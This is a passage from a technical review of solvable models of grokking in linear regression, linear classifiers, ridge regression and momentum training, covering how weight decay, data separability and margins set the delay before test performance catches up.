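For γ > 1, weight decay erases the student's random initial weights in the directions that the training inputs do not cover, at a rate proportional to λ, but the data contain no information about the teacher's weights in those directions. Since student and teacher start with weights of equal size, the permanent error falls from 1 − 1/γ of the initial test loss to about half of that. At γ = 1.5, about a sixth of the initial test loss remains however long training lasts, so Levi and colleagues cannot be right to suggest that the late-time behaviour is the same as for γ < 1. The student can generalize fully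 only if the teacher has little or no weight in the uncovered directions, as in the proofs of Xu and colleagues, which begin with a teacher that is zero everywhere.

### One hidden layer

With a hidden layer of linear units, the student's weights become a product of two matrices, and the speed of learning depends on the size of those matrices. Levi and colleagues treat that size as constant, which gives the earlier solution with a learning rate of η/(2k²) for k outputs, or fifty times slower for five outputs. This approximation requires the weights to move little compared with their initial size, as in the lazy regime. Levi and colleagues justify it by a small learning rate, but under gradient flow a smaller learning rate slows everything down equally and leaves the total change in the weights the same.

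In simulations with 1,000 inputs and five outputs, the adapted formulas followed the curves of linear networks with 50 and 200 hidden units. They also roughly matched a network with 200 tanh units. These networks behave almost linearly throughout training, so the agreement does not extend to networks that learn new features.

### Is the sudden rise an artefact?

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artefact of how they define accuracy. The training equations do not contain ε, and nothing changes in the student when its test loss passes ε/4. The late rise in accuracy therefore does not mark a transition from memorizing to understanding.

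This is right about the suddenness, but the lag is real. The table lists when the losses reach a given value, and at γ = 0.9 the test loss takes almost ten times as long as the training loss. The rise in test accuracy isn't very sudden, and it looks abrupt mainly on a logarithmic time axis. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, test accuracy passes 10% at about step 800, 50% at about step 10,600 and 95% at step 22,900.

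*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy in this model and found that accuracy rises more gradually as the delay grows. The paper lists values of γ slightly above 1, where the test loss cannot reach zero, but the equations give the same trend below 1. The trend also held in a two-layer network trained to compute the parity of some bits hidden among irrelevant random ones.

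A truly abrupt rise is also possible without any change in the features. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, constructs a classifier whose test inputs are numbers z between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and whose correct answer is the sign of z. Apart from a small term that dies out quickly, the classifier's output is

z(1 − 2 exp(−κt)),

where κ is a slow learning rate. Until t = ln 2/κ the bracket is negative and the classifier gets the signs wrong, and afterwards it gets them right. As κ shrinks, the jump from 0% to 100% comes later and takes less and less time. The squared error falls smoothly throughout and hardly changes during the jump. Amir chose the outputs by hand to make all the signs flip together, and claims only that such cases exist. Still, the example removes the tolerance from the argument, since a classifier's accuracy depends only on signs.

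Kumar and colleagues agree that accuracy is misleading in regression tasks and can be manipulated through the choice of metric. They track the loss instead, and report two-layer networks trained without weight decay whose test loss falls only after the training loss is low. The linear model can reproduce a lag between training and test loss, but not a late drop in test loss. Its test loss follows dL_test/dt = −4ηL_train, so it falls fastest at the start and steadily slows as the training loss shrinks.

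A late jump in accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has changed how it solves the task. A test loss that starts to fall faster on a linear time axis after the network has fit the training data is better evidence, because Levi's model cannot produce it.

### A linear classifier with a bias

*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) finds delayed generalization in a linear classifier, which requires no choice of tolerance. The student predicts the sign of w·x + b and trains on an exponential loss. A boundary through the origin separates the two classes, so the correct bias b is zero.

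Early in training, all the data influence b. Later, the loss comes almost entirely from the support vectors, the training points closest to the boundary. If one class has more support vectors than the other, b moves away from zero, to about half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. The boundary lies at a distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, so this shift first lowers test accuracy. As ‖w‖ keeps growing, the boundary moves back toward the origin and accuracy recovers, but extremely slowly, because ‖w‖ grows only as ln t.

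In two-dimensional experiments, the bias settled close to its predicted values, for example at 0.14 where the theory gives 0.144. On ordinary test data, accuracy reached 100% within about 100 passes through the training set. A long delay appeared only on a special test set whose points all lay very close to the boundary. On that set, with unequal numbers of support vectors, accuracy fell back to 50% and recovered only after a million passes. In a deep network that told handwritten 4s from 9s, the output bias also moved as predicted, but accuracy on the usual test images stayed near 100%. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

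Their theorem gives a lower bound on the time to generalize, and this bound grows exponentially with the imbalance between the support vectors. In these experiments the imbalance was so small that the bound is about one step, so it does not explain the delays they measured. The slow growth of ‖w‖ is a plausible cause of the delays, but the theorem does not establish its size here.

The paper also does not correct the regression results. It attributes the delay in Levi's model to a comparison of training loss with test accuracy, but Levi and colleagues compare accuracy on both data sets, using the same tolerance. The paper adds a separate source of delay that depends on where the test points lie, but in the regression model the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the delay appears on ordinary new examples.

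## Linear classifiers on separable and nearly separable data

The two solvable classifiers in this section can generalize late on ordinary test data, and the delay does not depend on a choice of tolerance. In one, the decision boundary moves slowly into the gap between two classes. In the other, the student first fits the noise in its training inputs, and further training takes a very long time to undo that fit.

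### A boundary that drifts into a gap

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) begin with inputs that are single numbers. Positive examples lie to the right of g and negative examples to the left of −g, leaving a gap of width 2g around zero. The density of examples falls off exponentially beyond each edge, as exp(−(x − g)) on the positive side. The student outputs x − b, and the sign of this output is the predicted class, so the student's only learned parameter, b, is the boundary between the classes. It trains on N examples of each class, with squared error and targets of +1 and −1.

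Because the classes are balanced, the targets cancel out of the gradient. Gradient flow gives

db/dt = x̄ − b, and therefore b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄) exp(−t),

where x̄ is the mean of all the training inputs and b₀ the starting value. Suppose b starts well to the right, among the positive examples. The training error vanishes when b passes the leftmost positive training example, at g + m. The test error vanishes only when b passes g itself. The distance from b to x̄ shrinks exponentially, so the time between these two events is

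delay = ln((g + m − x̄)/(g − x̄)).

The starting value no longer appears. Shortly before the end, a fraction 1 − exp(−(b − g)) ≈ b − g of the positive test examples is still misclassified, and b approaches the edge g at speed g − x̄. The test error therefore falls linearly, as ½(g − x̄)(t* − t), and reaches zero at a definite time t*.

All this requires x̄ to lie inside the gap. Otherwise, b settles among the examples of one class and the student keeps making errors indefinitely, sometimes even on its training data. Žunkovič and Ilievski call the probability that x̄ lies in the gap the grokking probability. The name is a little misleading because this probability includes every run that ends with zero test error, even those with hardly any delay.

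The case of two examples per class can be worked out by hand. Let P be the summed distance of the two positive examples from their edge, and Q the same for the negative ones. Then x̄ = (P − Q)/4. Each sum has density u exp(−u), so the difference v = P − Q has density ¼(1 + |v|) exp(−|v|). Integrating from −4g to 4g gives

grokking probability = 1 − (1 + 2g) exp(−4g),

which is about 0.20 at g = 0.1 and 0.73 at g = 0.5. With many examples, x̄ is nearly normal with variance 1/(2N), so a student with g = 0.1 needs about 190 examples per class to succeed 95% of the time.

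These results are exact, and Žunkovič and Ilievski also derive the full distribution of the delay. But the delays are short. With g = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the delay is 1.8 time units if x̄ = 0 and only 6.2 if x̄ = 0.099, at the edge of the gap. The chance of a delay longer than t falls as exp(−t). For two examples per class, narrowing the gap from g = 0.1 to g = 0.01 adds roughly 2.3 units to a typical delay but cuts the probability of success from 20% to 2%, so a narrow gap mostly produces failures. The model has only one relaxation time, and without a second, slower one it cannot easily reproduce delays hundreds of times longer than the time taken to fit the training data.

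### Why the two penalties differ

Žunkovič and Ilievski add two penalties on b. The L2 penalty is ordinary weight decay, (λ/2)b², and the L1 penalty is β|b|. The equation becomes

db/dt = x̄ − β sgn(b) − (1 + λ)b,

and the student now succeeds if |x̄| is smaller than

g(1 + λ) + β.

This effective half-gap replaces g in the formula for the grokking probability. Weight decay multiplies the gap, while the L1 penalty adds to it, so the L1 penalty has a much larger effect when the gap is small. The pull of weight decay is proportional to b, so it weakens as b approaches zero, where it matters most. The L1 pull has the same strength at any nonzero b and can hold b at exactly zero. For two examples per class and g = 0.01, the success rate is 2.0% without a penalty, 2.2% with λ = 0.1 and 21% with β = 0.1.

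Žunkovič and Ilievski suggest that L1 penalties might also improve generalization in deep networks. The model supports this only weakly, because its correct boundary is zero and both penalties push the boundary toward zero.

### Balls in many dimensions

In the second model, the positive examples fill a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, centred at distance s from the origin along the first axis. The negative examples fill the mirror image of this ball, and the two balls are separate if s > 1. The student predicts the sign of w·x, without a bias, so its boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. This hyperplane does not cut through either ball if w₁/‖w‖ is at least 1/s, where w₁ is the weight on the first axis.

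Until then, the plane slices a cap off each ball. A thin cap of height k has a base of radius proportional to √k, so its volume grows as k·k^((D−1)/2), or k^((D+1)/2). The test error therefore vanishes as (t* − t)^((D+1)/2). With D = 1, the error falls linearly, as in the first model. With D = 10, the exponent is 5.5, so the error approaches zero very gradually. The exponent depends only on the data near the surface of the ball. If their density grows as r^(−ξ) at small distances r from the surface, the exponent is lower by ξ.

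The delay and the grokking probability require approximations, because the solution contains the inverse of a random matrix. For many training examples, w₁ settles at a rate of about s², and the weights along the other axes decay at the much lower rate q = λ + 1/(D + 2). These useless weights are the slow mode. If they happen to start small, the plane clears the balls while w₁ is still settling, and the delay is short. Otherwise the delay is

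ln(s²/(s² − 1))/(2q),

whatever the starting weights. The distribution of delays thus has two peaks. (The 2022 version prints s⁴/(s⁴ − 1) inside the logarithm, but the conditions for zero error that it uses elsewhere give the formula above.) With D = 10, s = 1.01, no weight decay and typical starting weights, the training error vanishes after about 13 time units and the test error after about 37. That is a real delay, though a modest one.

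Without an L1 penalty, the grokking probability falls exponentially with D. With a well-chosen penalty, Žunkovič and Ilievski estimate that it stays above 90% even if the balls touch. The penalty suits this task too, because it favours solutions with few nonzero weights and the correct solution has only one.

### In what sense this is a second-order transition

Physicists call a transition first-order if the order parameter jumps, and second-order if it reaches zero continuously but with a kink or a power law at the critical point. In these models the order parameter is the test error, which reaches zero continuously and as a power of the remaining time. In the journal version of the same paper, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) also liken training time to inverse temperature and the infinite test set to an infinitely large system, without which no quantity could have a true kink.

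The mathematics is correct, but the word "transition" may overstate the result. As in the regression model, the student does not change abruptly at t*. The kink comes from the hard edge of the test data and would disappear if the two classes had overlapping tails. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), which claims a transition in the learned representation, groups this work with theories that have only one trainable layer.

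### Learning rule 30

Žunkovič and Ilievski tested the theory on a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells whose colours all update at the same time by a fixed rule. Under rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The student takes a row as input and predicts the next one, and the test set contains rows of every length.

The student is a tensor network, a model built by multiplying small arrays of numbers. It assigns a d × d matrix to each colour and summarises the context on each side of a position by multiplying the matrices of all the cells on that side. A linear classifier then takes the two summaries and the cell at that position as input. If the matrices stay fixed, only this classifier learns, and the task becomes a perceptron problem with 2d² features, however long the row is. For any rule with a limited neighbourhood, some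 choice of matrices leaves a gap between the two classes, so the test error can reach exactly zero in a finite time. In the standard theory of perceptrons, where every part of the input matters a little, the test error falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

In 2022 Žunkovič and Ilievski concluded that grokking happens because the rule being learned is local. In the 2024 version of the paper they claim only to provide evidence for this, and even that seems too strong. Their argument explains why the test error can reach zero, but not why it does so late. Networks also grok modular arithmetic, whose rule is not local because the answer depends on every input symbol.

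For the first test, they fixed random 2 × 2 matrices and examined three cases in which perfect accuracy was possible. They measured how the test error vanished, the effective dimension of the features and the exponent ξ of the density near the edge. Inserting the last two into the ball formula gives a prediction for the first:

| Case | Effective dimension | Estimated ξ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
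|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Only the first two are fairly close. All three values of ξ are also above 1, where the derivation no longer holds because the total number of examples near the edge would be infinite. The delays had two peaks in most cases, as predicted, but stronger weight decay often lengthened the delays, whereas it shortens them in the ball model.

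They then trained the matrices too, with about 1,000 runs per setting. The exponent was about 2.5 without a penalty, 0.9 with L2 and 0.7 with L1, although in the linear theory penalties do not affect it. On average, the effective dimension of the features dropped sharply just before the test error vanished. In some runs, however, the features formed clear geometric patterns while the test error was still high, and in others the error was close to zero without any visible pattern. So the link between structure and generalization that Liu and colleagues found in embeddings held on average, but not in every run.

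### One label for every point

Žunkovič and Ilievski get a finite t* only because their classes have hard edges. Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai, who also solved the regression model, drop that assumption in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*. In their task, the first coordinate of each input is +μ or −μ, and its sign is the label. The other d coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_B. The student is a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf)) for label y and output f. This loss keeps falling as yf grows but never reaches zero.

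A change of variables simplifies the problem. Multiply every input by its own label. The noise is symmetric, so its distribution stays the same, but the first coordinate is now +μ for every example, and every example has the label +1. The weight on a constant coordinate is just a bias. After rescaling, the student has to give a positive output

w·x + b

for points x that consist of d Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ = σ_B/μ. The task could hardly be simpler, because the student only has to raise b. On new points its accuracy is Φ(b/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so perfect generalization requires b to become infinitely large compared with ‖w‖.

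The student can also lower its training loss by turning w so that the noise in the training points happens to add to the output. This is memorization in an exact sense, since w contains no information about new points.

Once the training outputs are large, the logistic loss is nearly exponential, and the loss splits into two factors:

L = exp(−b) F(w), with F(w) = (1/N) Σ exp(−w·xᵢ).

Gradient flow then gives

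db/dt = η exp(−b) F(w) and dw/dt = −η exp(−b) ∇F(w).

The factor exp(−b) appears in both equations. As b grows, it slows w down more and more, but w still follows the path it would take without a bias, downhill on F. The outcome therefore depends on where that path leads.

If some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side, the points are *separable from the origin*. F then keeps decreasing as the weights grow in the direction perpendicular to that plane. Both b and ‖w‖ grow as ln t, and their ratio b/‖w‖ tends to 1/M, where M is the margin, the largest distance that such a plane can keep from the nearest training point. Test accuracy levels off at Φ(1/(σM)). If no such plane exists, growing w in any direction worsens the fit to some training point. F then has its minimum at a finite vector w∞, w converges to it, b grows without limit, and accuracy approaches 100%.

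Beck and colleagues prove this for any training set under gradient flow. Their proof uses a theorem by Soudry and co-authors about the late stages of training on logistic and similar losses.

### The critical ratio

How much data makes the points inseparable? Each noise vector x is exactly as likely as −x, so all 2^N ways of choosing the signs of N points are equally likely. Only some of these choices put all the points on one side of a plane. Wendel's theorem of 1962 counts them, and gives

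P(separable) = 2^(−(N−1)) Σ C(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

This is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. For large N, it jumps from 0 to 1 as d passes N/2, so the critical ratio is γ = d/N = 1/2. The student always generalizes eventually when γ is below 1/2, but never fully generalizes when γ is above it.

The threshold is γ = 1/2, rather than γ = 1 as in the regression model, because the student has to match only signs instead of exact numbers. It is an interpolation threshold only in a restricted sense. With a bias, the student can fit its training labels at any γ, but whether it could fit them from the noise alone changes at γ = 1/2.

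Wendel's formula is exact for every N and d, but the threshold is sharp only in the large-system limit. With N = 400, which Beck and colleagues used to measure the delay, about a fifth of random training sets are already separable at γ = 0.48. With N = 40,000, which they used in their larger simulations, practically none are.

### A race between the weights and the bias

Just below γ = 1/2 the training points are almost separable, so the minimum of F is very far away and w grows for a long time as if it could keep fitting the data from noise indefinitely. Accuracy depends on b/(σ‖w‖), so b has to outgrow a large ‖w∞‖. Because b grows only as ln t, the waiting time is exponential in ‖w∞‖.

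A long delay also requires the weights to learn faster than the bias early on. Accuracy depends on the weights through σw, which has a learning rate σ² times that of the bias, so strong noise speeds up the weights relative to the bias. Under gradient descent, the delay becomes arbitrarily long only if γ approaches 1/2 and σ grows. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size of each weight separately, speeds up the weights even without strong noise. With Adam, Beck and colleagues found a long delay at γ = 0.495 even with σ = 1, and test accuracy stayed at 50% at first, as in the experiments of Power and colleagues. With gradient descent, test accuracy started to rise immediately.

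The different growth rates of ‖w‖ and b also make the test loss rise and then fall. With the exponential loss, the average loss over new points is exp(−b + σ²‖w‖²/2). At first the second term grows faster than b, so the loss rises. Later ‖w‖ levels off while b keeps growing, and the loss falls. The regression model could not reproduce the early rise in validation loss that Power and colleagues saw, but this model can. Since this model has no features to learn, a late, accelerating drop in test loss doesn't prove that a network has learned new features.

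### Two points on a line

To calculate the delay, Beck and colleagues replace the whole training set by two points on a line. In the sign convention used here, one is at 1 and the other at −δ, where δ = 1 − 2γ. For γ < 1/2 the origin lies between them and they are inseparable. For γ > 1/2 both lie on the same side. The loss factor is

F(w) = ½(exp(−w) + exp(δw)),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

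w∞ = ln(1/δ)/(1 + δ),

which diverges as δ goes to zero, though only logarithmically. Suppose that the noise is so strong that w reaches w∞ almost at once. From then on, exp(b) grows in proportion to t. If new points are standard Gaussian numbers, the times at which test and training loss reach the same target have the ratio

t_test/t_train ≈ 2 exp(½ (ln δ)²).

This grows faster than any power of 1/δ. The formula is accurate only very close to the threshold. With the dropped terms included, the ratio is about 13 at γ = 0.45 and 62,000 at γ = 0.495.

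Beck and colleagues confirmed the formula numerically in the two-point model, in one case with a target loss of 10⁻⁵⁰. The delay is shorter at ordinary targets. The formula uses the exponential loss for new points as well as training points, which exaggerates the effect of the few new points that the student gets badly wrong. With the logistic loss and a target of 0.01, the ratio at γ = 0.495 is about 4,000. With an accuracy target, the delay grows more slowly still. For 95% accuracy, b must reach 1.645 w∞, so the time grows roughly as δ^(−1.645). The delay diverges in every case, at a rate that depends on the target.

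The two-point model is exactly solvable, but its connection to the full problem has not been proved. Beck and colleagues chose the position −δ so that the margin would depend on γ as it does for Gaussian data, and they support the choice with simulations. For the full problem, they prove a lower bound on ‖w∞‖ when the training set is nearly separable. But the bound divides a logarithm by the diameter of the data cloud, which grows as √d, so the bound becomes weak in the high-dimensional limit, where the threshold is sharp. It also does not determine how close to separable a typical training set is at a given γ. For Gaussian data in high dimensions, the evidence that ‖w∞‖ diverges at γ = 1/2 is therefore mainly numerical. It comes from averages over thousands of random training sets with N = 2,400. Beck and colleagues excluded the separable sets, and they think this probably biased the averages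 near the threshold.

### How far the result extends

The threshold does not require the noise to be Gaussian. Wendel's theorem requires only a symmetric distribution without special alignments, and simulations with two other kinds of noise at γ = 0.45 gave similar curves.

Perfect generalization is more fragile because it requires the first coordinate to be almost noiseless. With μ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, noise of 0.01 changed little, but with noise of 0.05 or 0.1, test accuracy stayed below 100% and the test loss eventually grew. The same happened when Beck and colleagues gave 1% or 5% of the points in the one-label problem the opposite label, based on the first coordinate. Test accuracy still rose late in both variants.

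Above the threshold, accuracy falls short of 100% by an amount that depends strongly on the noise. The margin M is proportional to σ, so the limiting accuracy depends on σ². At σ = 5, a margin of only 0.04 standard deviations limits accuracy to 84%.

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the student's outputs in the same kind of task and finds that this shifts the critical ratio from 1/2 to 1. Between these values, the unpenalized student overfits permanently, while the penalized student overfits at first and then generalizes after a delay that diverges as the penalty goes to zero. A critical ratio of 1 makes sense if the penalty gives every output a preferred finite value. The student then has to match numbers instead of signs, as in regression, and with fewer dimensions than samples it can do so only by setting w to zero and using the bias.

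### Two mechanisms compared

In the models of Žunkovič and Ilievski, the weights relax exponentially towards a fixed point, and the delay is the time between two crossings along the way. In one dimension, the test loss falls throughout the delay. In the model of Beck and colleagues, the bias has no fixed point, and the delay is long because a logarithm takes a long time to exceed a large constant. Vedantam and colleagues found the reverse case, in which slowly growing weights have to outgrow a misplaced bias.

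Žunkovič and Ilievski also use "critical" differently from Beck and colleagues. Their critical point is a moment in time that every successful run passes through, whereas Beck and colleagues' is a value of γ that no single run crosses. In the one-dimensional model, the closer counterpart to this critical γ is the edge of the gap. As x̄ approaches the edge from inside, the delay diverges, and beyond it the student never reaches zero test error.

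In both cases, the longest delays occur right next to the point where generalization fails, as they do at γ = 1 in regression. Beck and colleagues conjecture that this is true of grokking in general. They compare it to critical slowing down in physics, where a system takes longer to settle the closer it is to a phase transition. The conjecture fits the steep rise in training time that Power and colleagues saw when data were scarce. But Beck and colleagues say they cannot prove it rigorously, and they do not claim that separability is what matters in other tasks.

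## Ridge regression: delay set by weight decay

In ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, the longest delays also occur next to a point where generalization fails, in this case zero weight decay. The student can grok when it has more features than training samples (γ > 1), because only weight decay removes the random starting weights that Levi's student never lost in this range.

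Xu and colleagues study a student with output f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ turns the input into m fixed features and θ holds the m trainable weights. The teacher has the same form, with weights θ*, and its labels contain no noise. The student trains on n < m samples by gradient descent on

(1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

### Seen and unseen directions

The training samples span at most n of the m directions in weight space. We call these the seen directions and the rest the unseen directions. The squared errors have no gradient along the unseen directions, so only weight decay changes the weights along them.

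The simplest teacher is the zero function. Its weights are all zero, so each student weight equals its error. One step of gradient descent multiplies the weight along a seen direction by 1 − ην − ηλ, where ν is the eigenvalue of the sample covariance (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ for that direction. Along an unseen direction ν is zero, so the factor is 1 − ηλ.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, a squared error of 1 in an unseen direction shrinks as 0.9999^(2t), so it takes ln(100)/(2 × 0.0001), or about 23,000 steps, to reach 0.01. In a seen direction with ν = 0.5, 0.9499 replaces 0.9999, and the same reduction takes 45 steps (46 by the small-step approximation). At step 45, the squared error in the unseen direction is still 0.99.

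For a general target ε and small steps, the delay between the two is

delay ≈ (ln(1/ε)/2η) · (1/λ − 1/(ν + λ)),

which becomes ln(1/ε)/(2ηλ) when λ is much smaller than ν. When λ is much larger than ν, both directions shrink at nearly the same speed and the delay almost vanishes.

Unlike the slow directions in Levi's model with γ < 1, the unseen directions contribute nothing to the training loss, so the slow process does not show up in it.

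### The theorem

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues covers any teacher of the form θ*·φ(x). It assumes that no feature vector is longer than b and that the student's initial weights are independent and Gaussian with variance s². The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance is ν_min, and μ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction over all possible inputs. The training target is ε and the test target is c ≥ ε. If n and m − n are large, λ is small and the learning rate is below 1/(λ + b²), then all three parts of the theorem hold simultaneously with high probability.

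The training loss falls fast. The last step at which it is still above its target is at most

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ην_min),

where θ₀ is the initial weight vector. The usual convergence proof for ridge regression would not give this bound. It uses the slowest rate of the whole system, which is λ itself, and so makes the training loss look as slow as the test loss. Xu and colleagues split the weights into seen and unseen parts first and apply the argument only to the seen part. They need a small λ because weight decay keeps the student slightly away from a perfect fit. The training loss that remains at the end can be as large as (λ/2)‖θ*‖², and this has to stay below the target.

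The second part concerns the test loss, which stays high for a long time. The unseen part of the weights has an initial length of about s√(m − n) and shrinks by exactly 1 − ηλ per step. As long as it is much longer than θ*, the student must be far from the teacher. The first step at which the test loss reaches its target is therefore at least

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)s² / (2(√(c/μ) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ).

The printed theorem has n instead of η in the denominator, but the proof gives η. The bound on t₁ does not contain λ, while the bound on t₂ is proportional to 1/λ, so a small enough λ makes the gap between t₁ and t₂ arbitrarily long.

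Adding features may not be enough to satisfy the condition that m − n exceed 8c/(μs²). If no feature vector is longer than b, then μ is at most b²/m, which shrinks as features are added. The condition can therefore hold only if s² is larger than 8c/b², which means the initial weights have to be large enough to make the untrained student clearly wrong.

Finally, the test loss falls below ε and stays there. This is obvious for the zero teacher, because all the weights shrink to zero, but it needs an explanation for any other teacher.

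### How a nonzero teacher can be learned

With more features than samples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and weight decay selects one with a small norm. The teacher's weights θ* have zero training error, so the full objective at θ* is (λ/2)‖θ*‖². The student's final weights minimize that objective, so its value there is no larger, and their norm is therefore at most ‖θ*‖.

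Short weight vectors cannot overfit badly. Xu and colleagues show this with a standard bound based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For linear students whose weight vectors are no longer than θ*, the bound limits the test error to twice the training loss plus a term of order b²‖θ*‖²/√n. This term does not depend on the number of features m, so a sample size of order b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε² is enough to reduce it to order ε for any m.

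Whether this guarantee is useful depends on the features. If they all have the same variance, at most b²/m, then a student that always outputs zero has a test error of at most b²‖θ*‖²/m. This is already smaller than b²‖θ*‖²/√n, so for such features the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over ignoring the data.

The guarantee becomes useful when the teacher relies on strong features. Suppose one feature has variance ½, many thousands of weak features share another ½, and the teacher is the strong feature with weight 1. Always outputting zero then gives an error of ½. A student that puts weight w on the strong feature must fit the rest of the labels with weak features, which adds about n(1 − w)² to its squared length, where n is the number of samples. The total, w² + n(1 − w)², is smallest at w = n/(n + 1). With 100 samples, the shortest solution recovers about 99% of the correct weight.

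This student does grok, because its random initial weights on the weak features keep the test error near s²/2 long after it fits the training data, until weight decay removes them. It first reaches the solution that training without weight decay would give from the same random start. For small λ, it ends at the solution that such training would give from a start at zero. A student that starts at zero has no initial weights to remove and therefore no delay. Xu and colleagues describe the move from the first solution to the final one as a change from a badly chosen prior to a well-chosen one, since the initial weights act as the student's assumption about everything the data don't determine.

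### Experiments on the four settings

In their simulations, Xu and colleagues use Gaussian features with variance 1/m, a teacher of length 1 and a target of 0.01 for both training and test loss. The defaults are n = 100, m = 1,000, s² = 1, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. The product ηλ is the same as in the worked example, and a direct calculation again gives about 23,000 steps to reach the test target, compared with about 200 for the training target. The published bounds are looser, guaranteeing a fit by about step 1,500 and no generalization before about step 12,000.

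Lowering the weight decay lengthened t₂ in proportion to 1/λ. Raising the variance of the initial weights lengthened both times logarithmically, but t₂ increased much more. At the default settings, a tenfold increase in s² should add about 11,500 steps to t₂. The number of features made little difference to either time.

Using fewer samples lengthened the delay, but only because the student fitted them sooner. The loss is an average over samples, so each sample contributes more to the gradient when there are fewer of them. The time to generalization hardly changed, since the bound on t₂ depends on n only through ln(m − n). Ridge regression therefore does not explain what Power and colleagues saw in their transformers, which generalized much later when a little data was removed.

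These runs are a good test of the timescale but a poor test of learning. With a teacher of length 1 and features of variance 1/1,000, a student that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the target. The student therefore meets the target once its random initial weights have decayed, whether or not it has learned anything about the teacher. The sample size is also far too small for the theorem to guarantee generalization. With the constants from the proof, the guarantee would need tens of millions of samples at this target.

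Xu and colleagues also tested settings the theorem does not cover. In one, they fixed the hidden weights of a two-layer network at random values and trained only the output weights to imitate a single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This student is still linear in its trainable weights but cannot represent the teacher exactly. Weight decay and sample size had the same effects as before. The scale of the hidden weights affected the size of the test loss during the delay but hardly affected the delay's length. In another setting, moderate label noise left the grokking time almost unchanged. They have no proof for either case, and they warn that a very small λ may prevent generalization altogether when the student cannot represent the teacher.

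They also trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 samples. Its fitting and generalization times depended on all four settings in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression. But the teacher was again the zero function, and weight decay alone pushes any such network towards zero. The network had no features to discover, so the agreement is weak evidence about networks that must learn something. The proof does not carry over even for this teacher, because although each hidden unit stays close to its starting weights, a thousand tiny changes could together bring the output to zero early and eliminate the delay.

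When the features all have the same variance and the teacher is zero, the test loss is a sum of decaying exponentials and falls without a plateau or a late acceleration. Xu and colleagues obtain the plateau typical of grokking only when they measure accuracy as the share of test inputs with a squared error below 0.01, following Levi's definition.

### Momentum and two kinds of weight decay

Most networks train with some form of momentum, in which each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the linear model exactly for this case. If U is the training objective including the penalty, the update is

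v ← βv − η∇U(θ), θ ← θ + v.

Along an unseen direction, the weight q at successive steps satisfies

q_(k+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)q_k − βq_(k−1).

Trying q_k = rᵏ gives the quadratic equation r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0. If ηλ is below (1 − √β)², both roots are real, and the larger one sets the long-run speed. For small ηλ it is approximately 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), so the timescale is

(1 − β)/(ηλ) steps.

The factor 1 − β comes from momentum, which applies each gradient again in later steps with weights β, β² and so on. Including the first step, the gradient's total contribution is 1/(1 − β) times its initial one.

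This holds only if the penalty is part of the objective, which Kim calls coupled L2 regularization. Decoupled weight decay instead subtracts ηλθ directly from the weights at each step and leaves it out of v. Momentum then never multiplies the decay, and an unseen weight shrinks by 1 − ηλ per step whatever β is. Without momentum the two methods are identical. With β = 0.9, the worked example gives:

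| Method | Seen direction, ν = 0.5 (steps) | Unseen direction (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 45 | 23,000 |
| Momentum, coupled L2 | 44 | 2,300 |
| Momentum, decoupled decay | 44 | 23,000 |

The seen direction gains almost nothing because its error starts to oscillate, and the oscillation shrinks by a factor of only √β per step. Coupled regularization therefore cuts the delay itself by a factor of ten. The comparison covers only these two update rules, not the other variants in software libraries, and Kim does not analyse Adam.

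### Which unseen directions matter

The lower bound of Xu and colleagues is uninformative if μ = 0, which happens whenever some features are redundant. For example, if two features are always equal, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction on any input. Kim separates weight directions like this one from those that change predictions on new inputs but not on the training data. Both kinds decay at the same rate, but only the second affects the test loss. In Kim's numerical example, a student with 60 weights trains on 8 samples of 20-dimensional inputs. Eight directions affect the training predictions, 12 affect only predictions on new inputs, and 40 affect no predictions.

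This gives a way to change the delay without affecting the fit. Kim paused training after the fit, rescaled the part of the weights along the 12 directions, and resumed. The training predictions stayed the same up to rounding error, and the relaxation time shifted by the predicted amount, about 1,100 steps for a factor of ten. As Kim says, this confirms the algebra and the code, since the model is linear by construction.

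By the same analysis, the test loss can reach its target and later rise above it again if the teacher has weight in an unseen direction. Suppose the student's weight in that direction starts at 3 and the teacher's is 1. Weight decay pulls the student's weight down to 0, passing 1 on the way, so the squared error falls from 4 to 0 and then rises to 1. If the teacher lies entirely in the seen directions, the test loss instead settles at a value proportional to λ².

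### A test on modular addition

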